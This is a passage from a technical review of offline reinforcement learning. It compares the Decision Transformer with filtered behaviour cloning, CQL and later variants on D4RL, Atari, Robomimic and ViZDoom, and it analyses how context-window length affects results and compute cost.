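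On the medium and medium-replay datasets, including Reacher, Chen and colleagues report an average score of 56.1 for the Decision Transformer and 56.7 for cloning the top 10% of the data. The individual scores in their table average 54.9 for the Decision Transformer, so the gap is slightly larger than reported. Cloning did worse when it kept more of the data, scoring 52.7 with the top 25%, 49.4 with the top 40% and 39.5 with all of it. Chen and colleagues object that this method is unrealistic, because finding the best percentage requires trial runs in the environment. This objection is now somewhat weaker, because later studies fixed the figure at 10% for the walkers and got good results.

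On Atari, the results were the opposite. Cloning the top 10% scored 28.5 in Breakout and 2.5 in Pong, where the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and 106.1. In all four games, cloning the whole dataset worked better than cloning any subset. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data. The top 10% of an Atari dataset is 50,000 transitions, and the Decision Transformer can use the other 450,000 to learn about the game even if they led to low scores. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because cloning the top 10% of Hopper's medium-replay data scored 70.6, and by the paper's dataset sizes that is at most about 40,000 timesteps. Learning from Atari states, which are stacks of images, presumably takes many more examples than learning from Hopper states, which are 11 numbers each.

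Emmons and colleagues asked whether return conditioning needs a transformer at all. They used a plain network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, which receives the current state and a desired return and has no access to history. The return takes the form of an average per remaining timestep:

ω(t) = (r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(H)) / (H − t + 1)

Here H is the maximum length of an episode, and an episode that ends early counts as zero reward for the missing timesteps. On the nine walking datasets, this network averaged 71.7, compared with 74.7 for the Decision Transformer, 74.0 for cloning the top 10% of trajectories, and 51.9 for cloning everything. The transformer and its window of 20 timesteps together add perhaps three points on these tasks.

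Kumar, Peng and Levine concluded in 2019 that return conditioning works well only if training gives extra weight to better data. Emmons and colleagues suggest that earlier networks were too small. A return-conditioned network has to represent a different policy for each return a user might request, so it needs more capacity than one that learns a single policy. Such networks are awkward to tune offline, however, because networks with nearly identical errors on held-out data can earn different returns. On a set of kitchen tasks for a robot arm, the returns differed by a factor of up to 1.4.

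Emmons and colleagues also looked at what the simple network had learned from the Walker2d medium-expert data, a mixture of data from two policies. A target of 100 produced a score of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. Whatever the target, the scores corresponded to one of the two recorded policies rather than falling between them. They conclude that the network seems to imitate a subset of the demonstrations, much as filtered cloning does, but without needing the data to be filtered.

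If this is right, return conditioning should fail when there are no good episodes to imitate. On datasets of random play, the simple network averaged 3.8, the Decision Transformer 3.9 and filtered cloning 2.6. CQL averaged 10.1, mostly because of HalfCheetah. That is still a poor score, but a value-based method can at least learn something from data in which every episode is bad.

The comparison with imitation also depends on how much effort goes into the baseline. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, plain cloning scored 4.3 for Chen and colleagues, 9.8 for Bhargava and colleagues, and 36.6 for Emmons and colleagues, who tuned it as thoroughly as their own method. Bhargava and colleagues used a cloning network with about 77,000 weights, roughly a tenth of the 730,000 in their Decision Transformer. They tested filtered cloning, which imitates only the best trajectories, in a separate experiment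 but not in their main comparison.

Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) filled that gap in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*. They used the same set-up, with all reward given at the end, and trained a two-layer network half the size of the transformer to imitate the top 10% of trajectories. This filtered cloning averaged 78.2 against 75.4 for the Decision Transformer and scored higher on seven of the nine datasets. The Decision Transformer took about three times as long to train.

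Most of these wins are too small to mean much. In six of the nine datasets, the gap between the methods is smaller than the spread over the five seeds. The main exception is Hopper medium-replay, where filtered cloning scored 93.5 ± 8.1 and the Decision Transformer 71.6 ± 10.2. Without that dataset, the averages would be 76.3 and 75.9. Omori and colleagues conclude that the Decision Transformer is not preferable when rewards are sparse. Their results support this because filtered cloning does about as well with a smaller network and less computation, but they don't establish that filtered cloning produces better policies.

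Their explanation is that, when all the reward comes at the end, the return-to-go indicates only which training episodes were good, and a filter supplies the same information. But when they trained the Decision Transformer on the filtered data too, its average fell from 75.4 to 72.9, and the spread over seeds rose from 6.1 to 11.2. They take this as a sign that the transformer does learn something from poor trajectories. However, the drop is within the spread, and a larger network may need more data than a tenth of the dataset provides.

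Filtering did not lower success rates on Robomimic, a benchmark in which simulated robot arms lift and place objects. The filtered Decision Transformer succeeded in 91% of attempts, filtered cloning in 89% and the ordinary Decision Transformer in 86%. These are the best rates at any point during training, which overstates the performance of methods whose results fluctuate. The differences are again about the size of the spread.

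### Which data suits which method?

Bhargava and colleagues varied the training data to find out when each method does better. In one experiment with dense rewards, they ranked the D4RL trajectories by return and trained on only the best or the worst part. CQL reached its highest score with the best 5% of the data, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20%. But on medium-replay data, CQL's score declined as the share of the data grew from 20% to 80%, whereas the Decision Transformer never got worse with more data. A likely reason is that the returns-to-go let it distinguish good trajectories from poor ones. When trained on the worst trajectories, the Decision Transformer learned about a third faster than CQL on medium-replay data and about equally fast on medium-expert data.

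They also doubled the datasets by adding an equal amount of randomly generated behaviour. Plain cloning's performance fell the most. CQL and the Decision Transformer both lost less than 10% on average, but the effect on CQL varied widely between tasks. In Robomimic, CQL lost almost all of its performance at lifting a cube but nearly doubled its success rate at placing a can.

Robomimic also shows that CQL's advantage with dense rewards does not always hold. With dense rewards and data from partly trained agents, the Decision Transformer succeeded in 89.6% of attempts, cloning in 57.2% and CQL in 35.2%. CQL succeeded in only 2% of attempts at placing the can.

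The order changed again with human demonstrations, where cloning did best. Robomimic includes 200 demonstrations per task by one experienced operator and 300 by operators of mixed skill. Cloning succeeded in 91.3% of attempts when trained on the experienced operator's data, compared with 83.1% for the Decision Transformer and 45.6% for CQL. With the least skilled operators' data, the figures were 59.5%, 52.4% and 5.8%. Cloning also had the highest success rate for every other combination of operators in the study.

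To find out why, Bhargava and colleagues trained a transformer without returns-to-go. On the can-placing task, using the partly trained agents' data with reward only at the end, removing the returns lowered its success rate from 92.8% to 48.7%. With the experienced operator's demonstrations, removing them lowered the rate only from 96.0% to 94.6%. The human demonstrations all have the same return, so it doesn't help the transformer tell them apart. Using a transformer at all seems to hurt performance on human demonstrations. On a harder task called Square, it reached 53.3% with returns and 52.0% without, while a simple feedforward network reached 78.7%. Bhargava and colleagues suspect that a few hundred demonstrations are too few for a transformer.

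The kitchen tasks tested by Emmons and colleagues also use human demonstrations, and conditioning on return hurt performance badly there. Their simple network averaged 1.0 out of 100 when given a target return, compared with 51.5 for plain cloning. It scored 54.0 when given a description of the desired final state instead.

Task length also matters. The next table gives the success rates Bhargava and colleagues reported with the experienced operator's demonstrations, from the shortest task to the longest.

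| Task | Decision Transformer | Behaviour cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Can | 96.0% | 95.3% | 38.0% |
| Square | 53.3% | 78.7% | 5.3% |
| Transport | 1.3% | 29.3% | 0% |

The Decision Transformer's performance declined more slowly than CQL's as tasks got longer, but its success rate on the longest task was only 1.3%, which is weak support for the paper's description of it as a robust choice for long tasks. The evidence is stronger for mixed data. When random behaviour was added to the demonstrations, cloning did poorly and the Decision Transformer outperformed it.

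CQL did best in two conditions. The first was a simulated humanoid whose state has 376 numbers, where CQL averaged 55.8, the Decision Transformer 43.2 and cloning 17.0. The gap was largest on medium data, where CQL scored 49.5 and the Decision Transformer 23.7. The second condition was poor data combined with strong random disturbances.

These results don't identify one best method for the robot log from the start of this reference, which mixes good walks with many falls. If the log has a reward for every timestep, CQL is the natural first choice, though it carries some risk of instability. If the log records only how far each run got, filtered cloning and the Decision Transformer are both reasonable, and filtered cloning takes fewer resources to try. CQL is the only value-based method that Bhargava and colleagues tested. They would have liked to include others, but each data point in their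 plots took upwards of 1,000 hours of GPU computation.

### Newer variants

The strongest recent versions of the Decision Transformer score well above the 2021 original on the nine walking datasets. Most of them bring back a learned value function.

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports the highest average, 95.2, for Q-Align DT. This method keeps the usual training on recorded actions and adds an estimate of Q(s, a). During training, the program slightly raises or lowers the requested return and penalizes the network if the estimated value of its action moves in the opposite direction. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses a value function in training, and also in acting, to help decide how much of the recent history the model should use.

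Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, do without one. They give the transformer only states and actions, then use the latest return-to-go to scale and shift its output before it predicts the action. They argue that the earlier returns-to-go are redundant because the differences between them only repeat past rewards. Dropping them shortens the input from three tokens per timestep to two. The average rises from 75.0 to 82.6, and nearly half of the gain comes from one dataset, Hopper medium.

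| Method | Learned value function | Average over nine datasets | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Align DT | Yes | 95.2 | Yang and Zhang |
| QCS | Yes | 90.3 | Yang and Zhang |
| QT | Yes | 89.8 | Yang and Zhang |
| Trust Guided Decision Transformer | Yes | 86.3 | Gautam and colleagues |
| Value-Guided Decision Transformer | Yes | 84.1 | Gautam and colleagues |
| Decoupled Decision Transformer | No | 82.6 | Wang and colleagues |
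| Original Decision Transformer | No | 76.2 | Yang and Zhang |

The best score without a value function is about level with CQL, which averaged 80.6 and 83.6 in the two reruns. Wang and colleagues' table does not show this because it still lists the CQL scores from 2021, including the 48.6 and 26.7 on medium-replay data. Every method in the table that scores clearly above CQL estimates the value of actions, the part of reinforcement learning that the original Decision Transformer left out.

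The transformer's contribution to these hybrids is harder to judge. The value-based methods in Yang and Zhang's walker comparison date from 2021 and average about 76. Gautam and colleagues take most of their baseline scores from other papers. They call ReBRAC, a value-based method from 2023 that also keeps its actions close to the data, a strong baseline but leave it out of their comparison.

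## How much does the length of the context window matter?

In theory, a single timestep should often be enough, because the best policy in a Markov decision process needs only the current state. Both benchmarks nearly provide that full state. The D4RL walker observations include speeds as well as positions, and each Atari observation contains four consecutive frames.

A Decision Transformer with K = 1 receives one return-to-go and one state, and outputs one action. Chen and colleagues note that this version is very similar to the reward-conditioned policies that Kumar, Peng and Levine trained in 2019. It also resembles the plain network that Emmons and colleagues later used. Comparing K = 1 with longer windows therefore tests whether modelling sequences adds anything beyond conditioning on a return.

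### Atari without the history

Chen and colleagues made this comparison on four Atari games. The last column of the table repeats the scores of their cloning baseline, which had the same window but no returns-to-go.

| Game | Decision Transformer, K = 1 | Decision Transformer, K = 30 (Pong: 50) | Cloning with the full window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 73.9 ± 10 | 267.5 ± 97.5 | 138.9 ± 61.7 |
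| Qbert | 13.6 ± 11.3 | 15.1 ± 11.4 | 17.3 ± 14.7 |
| Pong | 2.5 ± 0.2 | 106.1 ± 8.1 | 85.2 ± 20.0 |
| Seaquest | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 2.1 ± 0.3 |

The longer window made a large difference in every game except Qbert, where the scores differ by much less than their spread. In Pong, the K = 1 model hardly learned to play. Its normalised score of 2.5 corresponds to a raw score of about −20, and the worst possible raw score is −21.

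Cloning with history beat the K = 1 Decision Transformer in all four games, although the Qbert gap is again within the noise. In these games, the history therefore contributed more than the return-to-go, the input that distinguishes the method from imitation. Past returns-to-go can't be the main reason the history helps, because the cloning network never received any.

A complete comparison would include a transformer given neither history nor return. The closest model is a simple feedforward network that Chen and colleagues trained to clone actions from the current state alone. They found that it performed worse than the cloning transformer but give no scores, and the two models differ in architecture as well as in history.

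The paper also reports scores for windows of intermediate length. Ten timesteps were enough for more than half of the gain in Breakout (183.2) and Seaquest (2.0). Both games scored somewhat lower at K = 50 than at K = 30, but the differences were within the spread. Pong scored 32.2 ± 51.9 over three seeds at K = 10, about what we would expect if one run learned the game and two failed. At K = 30 it scored 94.6 ± 10.5, so all three runs must have learned it.

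### Recognising who was playing

Chen and colleagues hypothesize that when the data comes from many policies, the context may let the transformer identify which policy generated the actions, and that this may help it learn. The Atari data does come from many policies, since it covers the training of DQN agents from their early, poor play to their best.

A small example shows how this would work. Suppose two policies, A and B, produced equal shares of the data. In every state, A goes left 90% of the time and B goes left 10% of the time. A model with K = 1 can't tell them apart, so its best prediction is the average:

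P(left) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

A model that has just seen two moves to the left can apply Bayes' rule:

P(A | left, left) = (0.5 × 0.9²) / (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²) = 0.988

P(next is left) = 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 = 0.89

| Earlier actions in the window | Probability that A is acting | Predicted probability of left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Left, left | 0.99 | 0.89 |
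| Left, right | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The cross-entropy loss falls accordingly, from an average of 0.69 with no earlier actions to 0.47 with one and 0.41 with two. The limit is 0.33, which a model would reach if its input identified the acting policy.

Giving the model history can lower its prediction loss a good deal without changing the expected return. Suppose every move to the left earns a reward of 1. The K = 1 model goes left half the time and earns an average of 0.5 per timestep. The model with history earns more in some rollouts, because an early move to the left makes it continue like A, and less in others, because an early move to the right makes it continue like B. Its average is still 0.5.

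Now suppose the agent can get past an obstacle only by making three moves in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The K = 1 model succeeds 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³), because it picks each direction independently of its earlier moves. The model with history succeeds 73% of the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89), the same rate as the two original policies. Recognising the policy helps here because each policy is more consistent than a blend of the two.

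The return-to-go can make the history unnecessary. In the first version of the example, A earns far more than B, so a request for a high return already points to A. History helps most when the policies earn similar returns through incompatible actions. History can also mislead the model, because during a rollout the window contains the model's own actions.

Robot data suggests that a mixture of policies doesn't by itself create a need for history if the return-to-go distinguishes good behaviour from bad. The machine-generated Robomimic data comes from an agent at several stages of its training (5 for lifting a cube and 13 for placing a can, by Omori and colleagues' count). Bhargava and colleagues used a context window of K = 1 on these tasks, and their Decision Transformer did well with returns-to-go and much worse without them. They didn't report results for longer windows on Robomimic,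 so K = 1 may not be the best choice even there.

A direct test of the hypothesis on Atari would vary the number of policies in the data. If the hypothesis is right, a long window should help less when all the data comes from nearly the same policy. Bhargava and colleagues had suitable samples for this test. They divided the DQN agent's training into 50 stages and drew samples of 500,000 timesteps, either from all the stages or only from stage 40, 45 or 49 onwards. But they averaged their Atari results over these samples, and their detailed scores for different context lengths cover only the sample from all 50 stages.

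### Information that the frames leave out

The history might instead supply facts about the game that four frames don't show. One such fact in the Atari data is the previous action, which affects what happens next because the emulator sometimes repeated it. The frames don't record this action directly, but a window of two or more timesteps includes it.

A lack of information can't explain the K = 1 Decision Transformer's collapse in Pong. Like that model, the DQN agents that produced the data chose their actions from four frames, and their best games reached a score of about 20 out of a possible 21. Four frames are therefore enough to play Pong almost perfectly, but the K = 1 model failed to learn how to use them.

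The same fact limits what a cloning network can learn from history. A DQN agent's choice depends on the current frames, its network's weights at that moment and some random exploration. For a given set of weights, earlier frames and actions give no further information about the choice. An ideal imitator could therefore gain from the history only by recognising the stage of training, as in the example of A and B. A real network trained on 500,000 transitions is not ideal, though, and may learn to predict the choice more easily from the previous action than from the position of a few pixels.

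Hidden information is a better explanation in first-person games. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (Moodley, Thambi and colleagues, 2024) trained Decision Transformers on two scenarios from ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooter Doom. The state is a colour image of the player's view, so it omits anything behind the player. The agent that recorded the data had a recurrent network, so its actions could depend on things no longer in view. Each scenario's data came from a single well-trained agent, so the policy-identification hypothesis can explain little here.

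In the first scenario, Deadly Corridor, the player has to get past several attackers to reach a green vest. A context length of 30 did not work, so Moodley and colleagues raised it to 60. They did this mainly so that enough training windows would include the moment when the player reaches the vest, and less to give the model more memory.

In the second scenario, My Way Home, the player starts in a random room of a maze and has to find the vest, for a maximum return of 1. The ordinary Decision Transformer failed with K = 30 but averaged 0.243 ± 0.178 with K = 60, so the longer window helped. A player in these games takes several actions at once, such as turning while walking forward, and the ordinary model packs them into one token. Moodley and colleagues' modified version gives each action its own token and adds state information to that token. It averaged 0.964 with K = 30 and 0.928 with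 K = 60. A failure at K = 30 can therefore come from a poor representation of the input rather than a lack of memory.

They also looked at which tokens the modified model attended to. In one Deadly Corridor episode, the attack actions at timesteps 31 and 32 attended to the state at timestep 21, when the player was firing at an enemy. The model evidently used information from ten timesteps earlier. Attention weights alone don't establish that it played better as a result.

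### More predictions in each update

A longer window also provides more training examples, since every timestep in the window is one. If the number of windows per batch stays fixed, a model with K = 30 learns from 30 times as many predictions per batch as a model with K = 1.

The Atari settings suggest that this happened. Chen and colleagues list no separate batch size or number of passes through the data for K = 1. They set the length of the learning-rate schedule to 2 × 500,000 × K tokens, which fits a program that starts one window at each of the 500,000 transitions and counts K predictions per window. If so, the number of updates is the same for every K, while the number of predictions grows with K.

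| | K = 1 | K = 30 | Pong, K = 1 | Pong, K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows per update | 128 | 128 | 512 | 512 |
| Predicted actions per update | 128 | 3,840 | 512 | 25,600 |
| Predicted actions per pass | 0.5 million | 15 million | 0.5 million | 25 million |

The additional predictions are for the same recorded actions with different amounts of history, so they add no new data. But each update uses more examples, which may make training succeed more reliably. This would fit the Pong results at K = 10, where apparently only one run in three learned the game. Chen and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that context improves training dynamics.

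Two experiments could separate the effects. One would give the K = 1 model 30 times as many windows per batch, so that both models make the same number of predictions. The other would train a model with K = 30, which also trains it on short histories, but give it only the current timestep when it acts. If this model still played Pong well, the benefit of the long window would come from training. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Bhargava and colleagues report either experiment. Bhargava and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so the number of predictions grew with K in their comparisons too.

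The number of predictions made in training seems to matter less on the walking robots than on Atari. With 100,000 updates of 64 windows, a model with K = 5 makes 32 million predictions and one with K = 100 makes 640 million, yet Chen and colleagues found similar scores. The largest of the robot datasets has 2 million timesteps, so even the K = 5 model was trained on each recorded action about 16 times on average. The K = 1 model on Atari was trained on each action at most five times, once per pass through the data, and it had to learn from images.

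### Longer windows on the walking robots

Bhargava and colleagues tested context length on both benchmarks. On Atari, the average score was highest at K = 64. They suspect that longer windows made the model overfit to particular trajectories. On D4RL, contexts longer than one timestep gave no benefit on average. The next table shows part of their detailed results, which start at K = 10.

| Dataset | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 30 | K = 50 | K = 70 |
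|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 42.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 67.6 | 71.0 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 83.8 |
| Walker2d, medium | 75.4 | 75.3 | 75.8 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 37.0 | 37.7 | 35.7 | 35.4 | 36.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 80.1 | 84.3 | 91.4 | 88.0 | 90.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 69.7 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 64.6 | 63.5 |

The length of the context window, K, hardly affects scores on HalfCheetah. With a longer window, Hopper improves by 10 to 16 points, with most of the gain by K = 30, and Walker2d gets slightly worse on medium-replay data. The average over the six datasets hides these differences between the robots. It is 62.1 at K = 10, 66.0 at K = 30 and 65.1 at K = 70.

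Another series of runs extends K to 1,024, which is longer than a full episode of 1,000 timesteps. Increasing K from 32 to 1,024 raises HalfCheetah's score from 86.3 to 91.4, while Hopper stays near 109 and Walker2d near 108. The paper's caption labels the data medium-replay, but the runs almost certainly used medium-expert data, because HalfCheetah scores between 35 and 38 on medium-replay data in the table above, and between 86 and 88 on medium-expert data in a separate series with K from 10 to 50.

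Policy identification doesn't explain the pattern. The medium datasets each come from one policy, so the model doesn't need to identify which policy produced the data, yet Hopper gained most from longer windows on medium data. Walker2d's medium-replay data comes from many stages of training, but longer windows did slightly worse on it. This is a weak test, however, because ten timesteps of joint movements may already be enough to recognise a policy. A stronger test would compare K = 1 with K = 10 on each dataset separately.

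Part of the gain on Hopper may be chance. When Bhargava and colleagues changed the number of layers instead, the score on Hopper's medium data varied between 63.3 and 73.4 with no clear trend. The scores above 80 are outside that range, so the longer window probably helps, though nobody has established why.

Omori and colleagues explain why history might help so little on such tasks. If the environment has a Markov state, a Decision Transformer without returns-to-go should learn a policy similar to that of an ordinary behaviour cloning network that sees only the state. This argument is strongest when the data come from a single policy. When the data come from a mixture, as in the example of A and B, a model with history can follow one policy at a time, whereas a model without it blends them.

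In another study of the same robots, a window of intermediate length worked best. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, combined a Decision Transformer with a learned value function, using rewards estimated from human judgements. On medium-replay data, their method worked best with K = 20 for Hopper and Walker2d and K = 5 for HalfCheetah. They argue that a very short window leaves out useful history and a very long one adds redundant information.

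Their method gives K a second job, however. To estimate the value of an action, it adds up the estimated rewards over the rest of the window and then adds a value estimate for the window's last state:

Q target at timestep i = r(i) + γ r(i+1) + … + γ^(t−i−1) r(t−1) + γ^(t−i) Q(t)

Here t is the last timestep in the window. With K = 20, the sum contains up to 19 estimated rewards, each with its own error, and a longer window adds more. Tu and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the greater variance of these value estimates. An ordinary Decision Transformer has no such estimates, so their result is only partly relevant to it.

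### Cost and choice of K

The cost of a longer window has two parts. For a layer of width d and a window of n = 3K tokens, the number of multiplications is roughly

12d²n + 2dn²

The first term is the work done on each token separately, which grows in proportion to the window's length. The second is self-attention, which compares every token with every other, so doubling the window's length quadruples this term. With the vector width of 128 that Chen and colleagues used, one layer needs the following work per window.

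| K | Tokens | Work on separate tokens | Self-attention | Total relative to K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 million | 0.002 million | 0.05 |
| 20 | 60 | 11.8 million | 0.9 million | 1 |
| 100 | 300 | 59 million | 23 million | 6.4 |
| 1,024 | 3,072 | 604 million | 2,416 million | 237 |

The linear and quadratic parts of the computation are equal at 768 tokens, or K = 256. Below that length, the quadratic part is the smaller of the two. In training, a longer window also yields more predictions, so the computation per prediction barely changes while the window is short. When the model acts, it uses only the newest prediction, so a larger K makes each decision slower.

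The number of tokens per timestep also matters. In Deadly Corridor, Moodley and colleagues used four action tokens instead of one, so 60 timesteps took up 360 tokens rather than 180. This doubles the part of the computation that grows linearly with the number of tokens and quadruples the part that grows quadratically.

The results suggest that K = 20 is a reasonable default when the state is complete and consists of a few numbers, as with the walking robots, though K = 1 or 5 may do just as well. The Hopper results are a reason to try 30 to 60 as well before choosing a value. Short episodes may need less context, and Chen and colleagues chose K = 5 for Reacher.

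For games with stacked frames and data from many stages of training, a context window of about 30 timesteps is a good choice, and adjusting the length further is hardly worthwhile. Bhargava and colleagues measured Breakout scores from 213 to 263 for window lengths between K = 30 and K = 48, with a spread of 50 to 68 at each setting. If the state is a single image, or otherwise omits something important, the window should reach back to where the missing information last appeared, if practical. Tests of K = 1 should also use a larger batch, or the comparison will partly measure the amount of training.

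Choosing K is harder when trial runs are impossible. We can still compare prediction errors on held-out trajectories, but a longer window can lower the error without raising the return, as it did when A and B differed only in how often they went left. If K = 20 predicts the recorded actions much better than K = 1, though, we can infer that the history contains information missing from the current state and return-to-go, such as the identity of the controller or the contents of its memory.

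The robot log from the start of this reference could well show such a gap, because it mixes several unidentified controllers. The return-to-go separates most walks from most falls, but there is still a risk that two good controllers walk with different gaits and the model switches between them mid-stride. A window that covers a stride or two should show which gait is under way, and at 20 timesteps it would still need little compute.

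## When does more history do harm?

Extra history can hurt because the dataset is limited. A network can in principle learn to ignore what it doesn't need, but each additional token gives it another chance to learn a coincidental pattern. History can also lead the model to imitate a poor trajectory, which helps it predict the recorded actions but lowers the return. In a rollout, the model's own actions fill the window, so the input may look unlike anything in the training data.

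### Old returns-to-go

With K = 20, a Decision Transformer receives 20 returns-to-go, and Wang and colleagues argue that the 19 older ones are redundant, because the latest one and the rewards received in between determine the rest:

R̂(t−k) = r(t−k) + … + r(t−1) + R̂(t)

The returns-to-go 6, 5, 5 and 3, for example, contain the same information as the latest value, 3, together with the rewards 1, 0 and 2. The older values therefore add information about past rewards but none about the future.

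Past rewards could still help if they revealed something about the current state. In a partially observable problem, the best summary of the past is the belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state given the observations and actions so far. The standard formula for updating it doesn't use rewards, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the model needs only the observations, the actions and the latest return-to-go. They acknowledge that this fails when rewards carry information that the observations lack. For example, if a robot earned a reward for touching an object that its sensors can't detect, past rewards would be evidence of where the object is.

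The derivation establishes that old returns-to-go are unnecessary under these assumptions, not that they do harm. To find out, Wang and colleagues built the Decoupled Decision Transformer, which keeps returns out of the token sequence and uses only the latest one, to scale and shift the transformer's output x, a vector of 128 numbers:

adjusted x = scale(R̂) × (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x) + shift(R̂)

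The scale and the shift are also vectors of 128 numbers, each a linear function of the return-to-go. Wang and colleagues compared this design with a much smaller change, which kept the original architecture and only masked the old return tokens.

| Dataset | Original | Old returns masked | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.5 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| Hopper, medium | 68.3 | 69.1 | 99.4 |
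| Walker2d, medium | 74.3 | 74.1 | 78.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 36.2 | 36.6 | 37.8 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 83.1 | 82.7 | 92.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 66.9 | 67.2 | 77.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 88.1 | 89.6 | 94.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 106.8 | 107.7 | 111.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 108.6 | 107.9 | 109.5 |
| Average | 75.0 | 75.3 | 82.6 |

Masking the old returns raised the average by only 0.4 points, while the full redesign raised it by 7.7. If the redundant tokens were the main problem, masking them should have helped much more. But a mask that hides only the return tokens may not remove their information completely. In the first layer, the vector for an earlier state can take in the return-to-go of its own timestep, and in the second layer the current state can attend to that vector.

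A more likely explanation is that the new design makes better use of the latest return-to-go. In the original, self-attention has to pick it out from about 60 tokens, whereas in the decoupled version it directly multiplies every number the model uses to predict the action. This fits Srivastava and colleagues' earlier success with multiplying command and state.

An experiment by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decision ConvFormer*, supports this. They replaced the returns-to-go with zeros during rollouts of a Decision Transformer trained on Hopper's medium data. Its score fell only slightly, so the model had made little use of the returns-to-go. The decoupled version also gained most on this dataset.

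The form of the adjustment also matters. When Wang and colleagues computed the scale and shift with two layers instead of one, the Hopper medium score dropped from 99.4 to 90.3. They attribute the improvement to the model's attention, which concentrates on recent timesteps when the returns are removed. This suits a Markov decision process, but the attention maps don't show whether the change in attention caused the higher scores.

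The redesign made no difference in 2048, a puzzle game in which the player merges numbered tiles. The original, masked and decoupled models all earned an average of 0.93. The agent earned a reward of 1 for creating a 128 tile and nothing otherwise, so every return-to-go in the window was the same until then. Repeating the same return-to-go did no visible harm, though the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference between the models.

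### When old returns help

Later in the year, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, compared several ways of supplying the return outside the token sequence. For the walking robots, they again used a scale and shift after the transformer. All nine scores and their margins of error are identical to those of the Decoupled Decision Transformer, so they can't count as independent confirmation.

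The new evidence comes from Adroit, a set of D4RL tasks in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, a hammer or a door. Here the scale and shift didn't work well, even when applied before the transformer. Two other methods did better. One attaches each return-to-go to the state of the same timestep, and averaged 45.6 over six datasets, compared with 32.2 for the original Decision Transformer. The other uses a form of attention to compare the whole sequence of returns with the whole sequence of states, and its best version averaged 48.3. The paper's headline average of 53.1 is higher because it uses the best version for each dataset, which takes trial runs to find.

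Both methods shorten the input to two tokens per timestep but keep the old returns inside the state tokens. Wang and colleagues think these returns matter on Adroit because a tiny change in the state can cause a large jump in the reward, so a past reward reveals an event that is barely visible in the states.

For such cases, the January paper recommends a sensible compromise, adding the reward to the state as one more number, which keeps the information without using a separate token. With a third fewer tokens, the computation for self-attention falls to 4/9 of what it was. At K = 20, however, self-attention is a small part of the total, so by the formula in the previous section the computation per layer falls by about 35%.

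### Attention or local filters

Even without redundant returns, a model may spread its attention too widely. Kim and colleagues found that a Decision Transformer with K = 20, trained on Hopper's medium data, attended to tokens across the entire window. They had expected it to concentrate on the latest tokens because the task is a Markov decision process. They then removed the queries and keys and trained the attention weights directly, using the same weights for every input. These weights concentrated on nearby tokens, and the model scored much higher.

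This led them to replace attention with a simple filter. In their Decision ConvFormer, each number in a token's vector becomes a weighted sum of the corresponding numbers in that token and the five before it:

output(p) = w(0)·x(p) + w(1)·x(p−1) + … + w(5)·x(p−5)

Here p is the token's position. The weights w are fixed after training, with separate sets for return, state and action positions. Six tokens cover about two timesteps, but the model has three layers, and each reaches five tokens further back, so the prediction can depend on the 15 tokens before the current state, or five timesteps.

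If distant tokens were the problem, shortening a Decision Transformer's window should also improve it. Kim and colleagues tested this, and the table shows averages over the medium and medium-replay data.

| Robot | Decision Transformer, K = 20 | K = 8 | K = 2 | Decision ConvFormer, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 77.0 | 74.8 | 72.5 | 93.4 |
| Walker2d | 73.4 | 72.5 | 71.6 | 77.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 39.8 | 39.3 | 39.4 | 42.2 |

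Shortening the window made the Decision Transformer slightly worse, and lengthening the filters didn't hurt them much. On Hopper's medium data with K = 20, filters covering 30 tokens scored 93.5, against 94.2 for filters covering six. The filters' advantage therefore seems to come more from using a few fixed weights instead of attention than from leaving out older timesteps. The filters reduce this part of the network from about 198,000 weights to 8,000, and a model with fewer weights is less likely to fit coincidences in the data.

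The size of the gain also depends on the settings. The most impressive result, an increase from 68.4 to 92.5 on Hopper's medium data, needed vectors of 256 numbers. With the usual 128, the filters scored 69.7 and the Decision Transformer 63.1. Over the nine walking datasets, the filters averaged 82.2 and the Decision Transformer 76.4, with the best of six target returns for each.

On Atari, the filters with K = 8 averaged 86.2 over eight games, and the Decision Transformer with K = 30 or 50 averaged 62.2. A hybrid that used the longer window, with filters in the first five layers and attention in the last, averaged 94.7. But nearly all of its lead over the pure filters came from Breakout, where it scored 416.0 ± 105.4 against their 352.7 ± 44.7. So a network that handles eight timesteps well may get most of the benefit that Chen and colleagues found in long Atari windows.

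The best window length depends on the architecture. *Decision MetaMamba* (2026) reports that most models in its comparison did best with 20 timesteps, while its own model did best with 8. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their filters don't suit tasks with partial observability, where the model may need information from much earlier.

### A poor past that leads to a poor future

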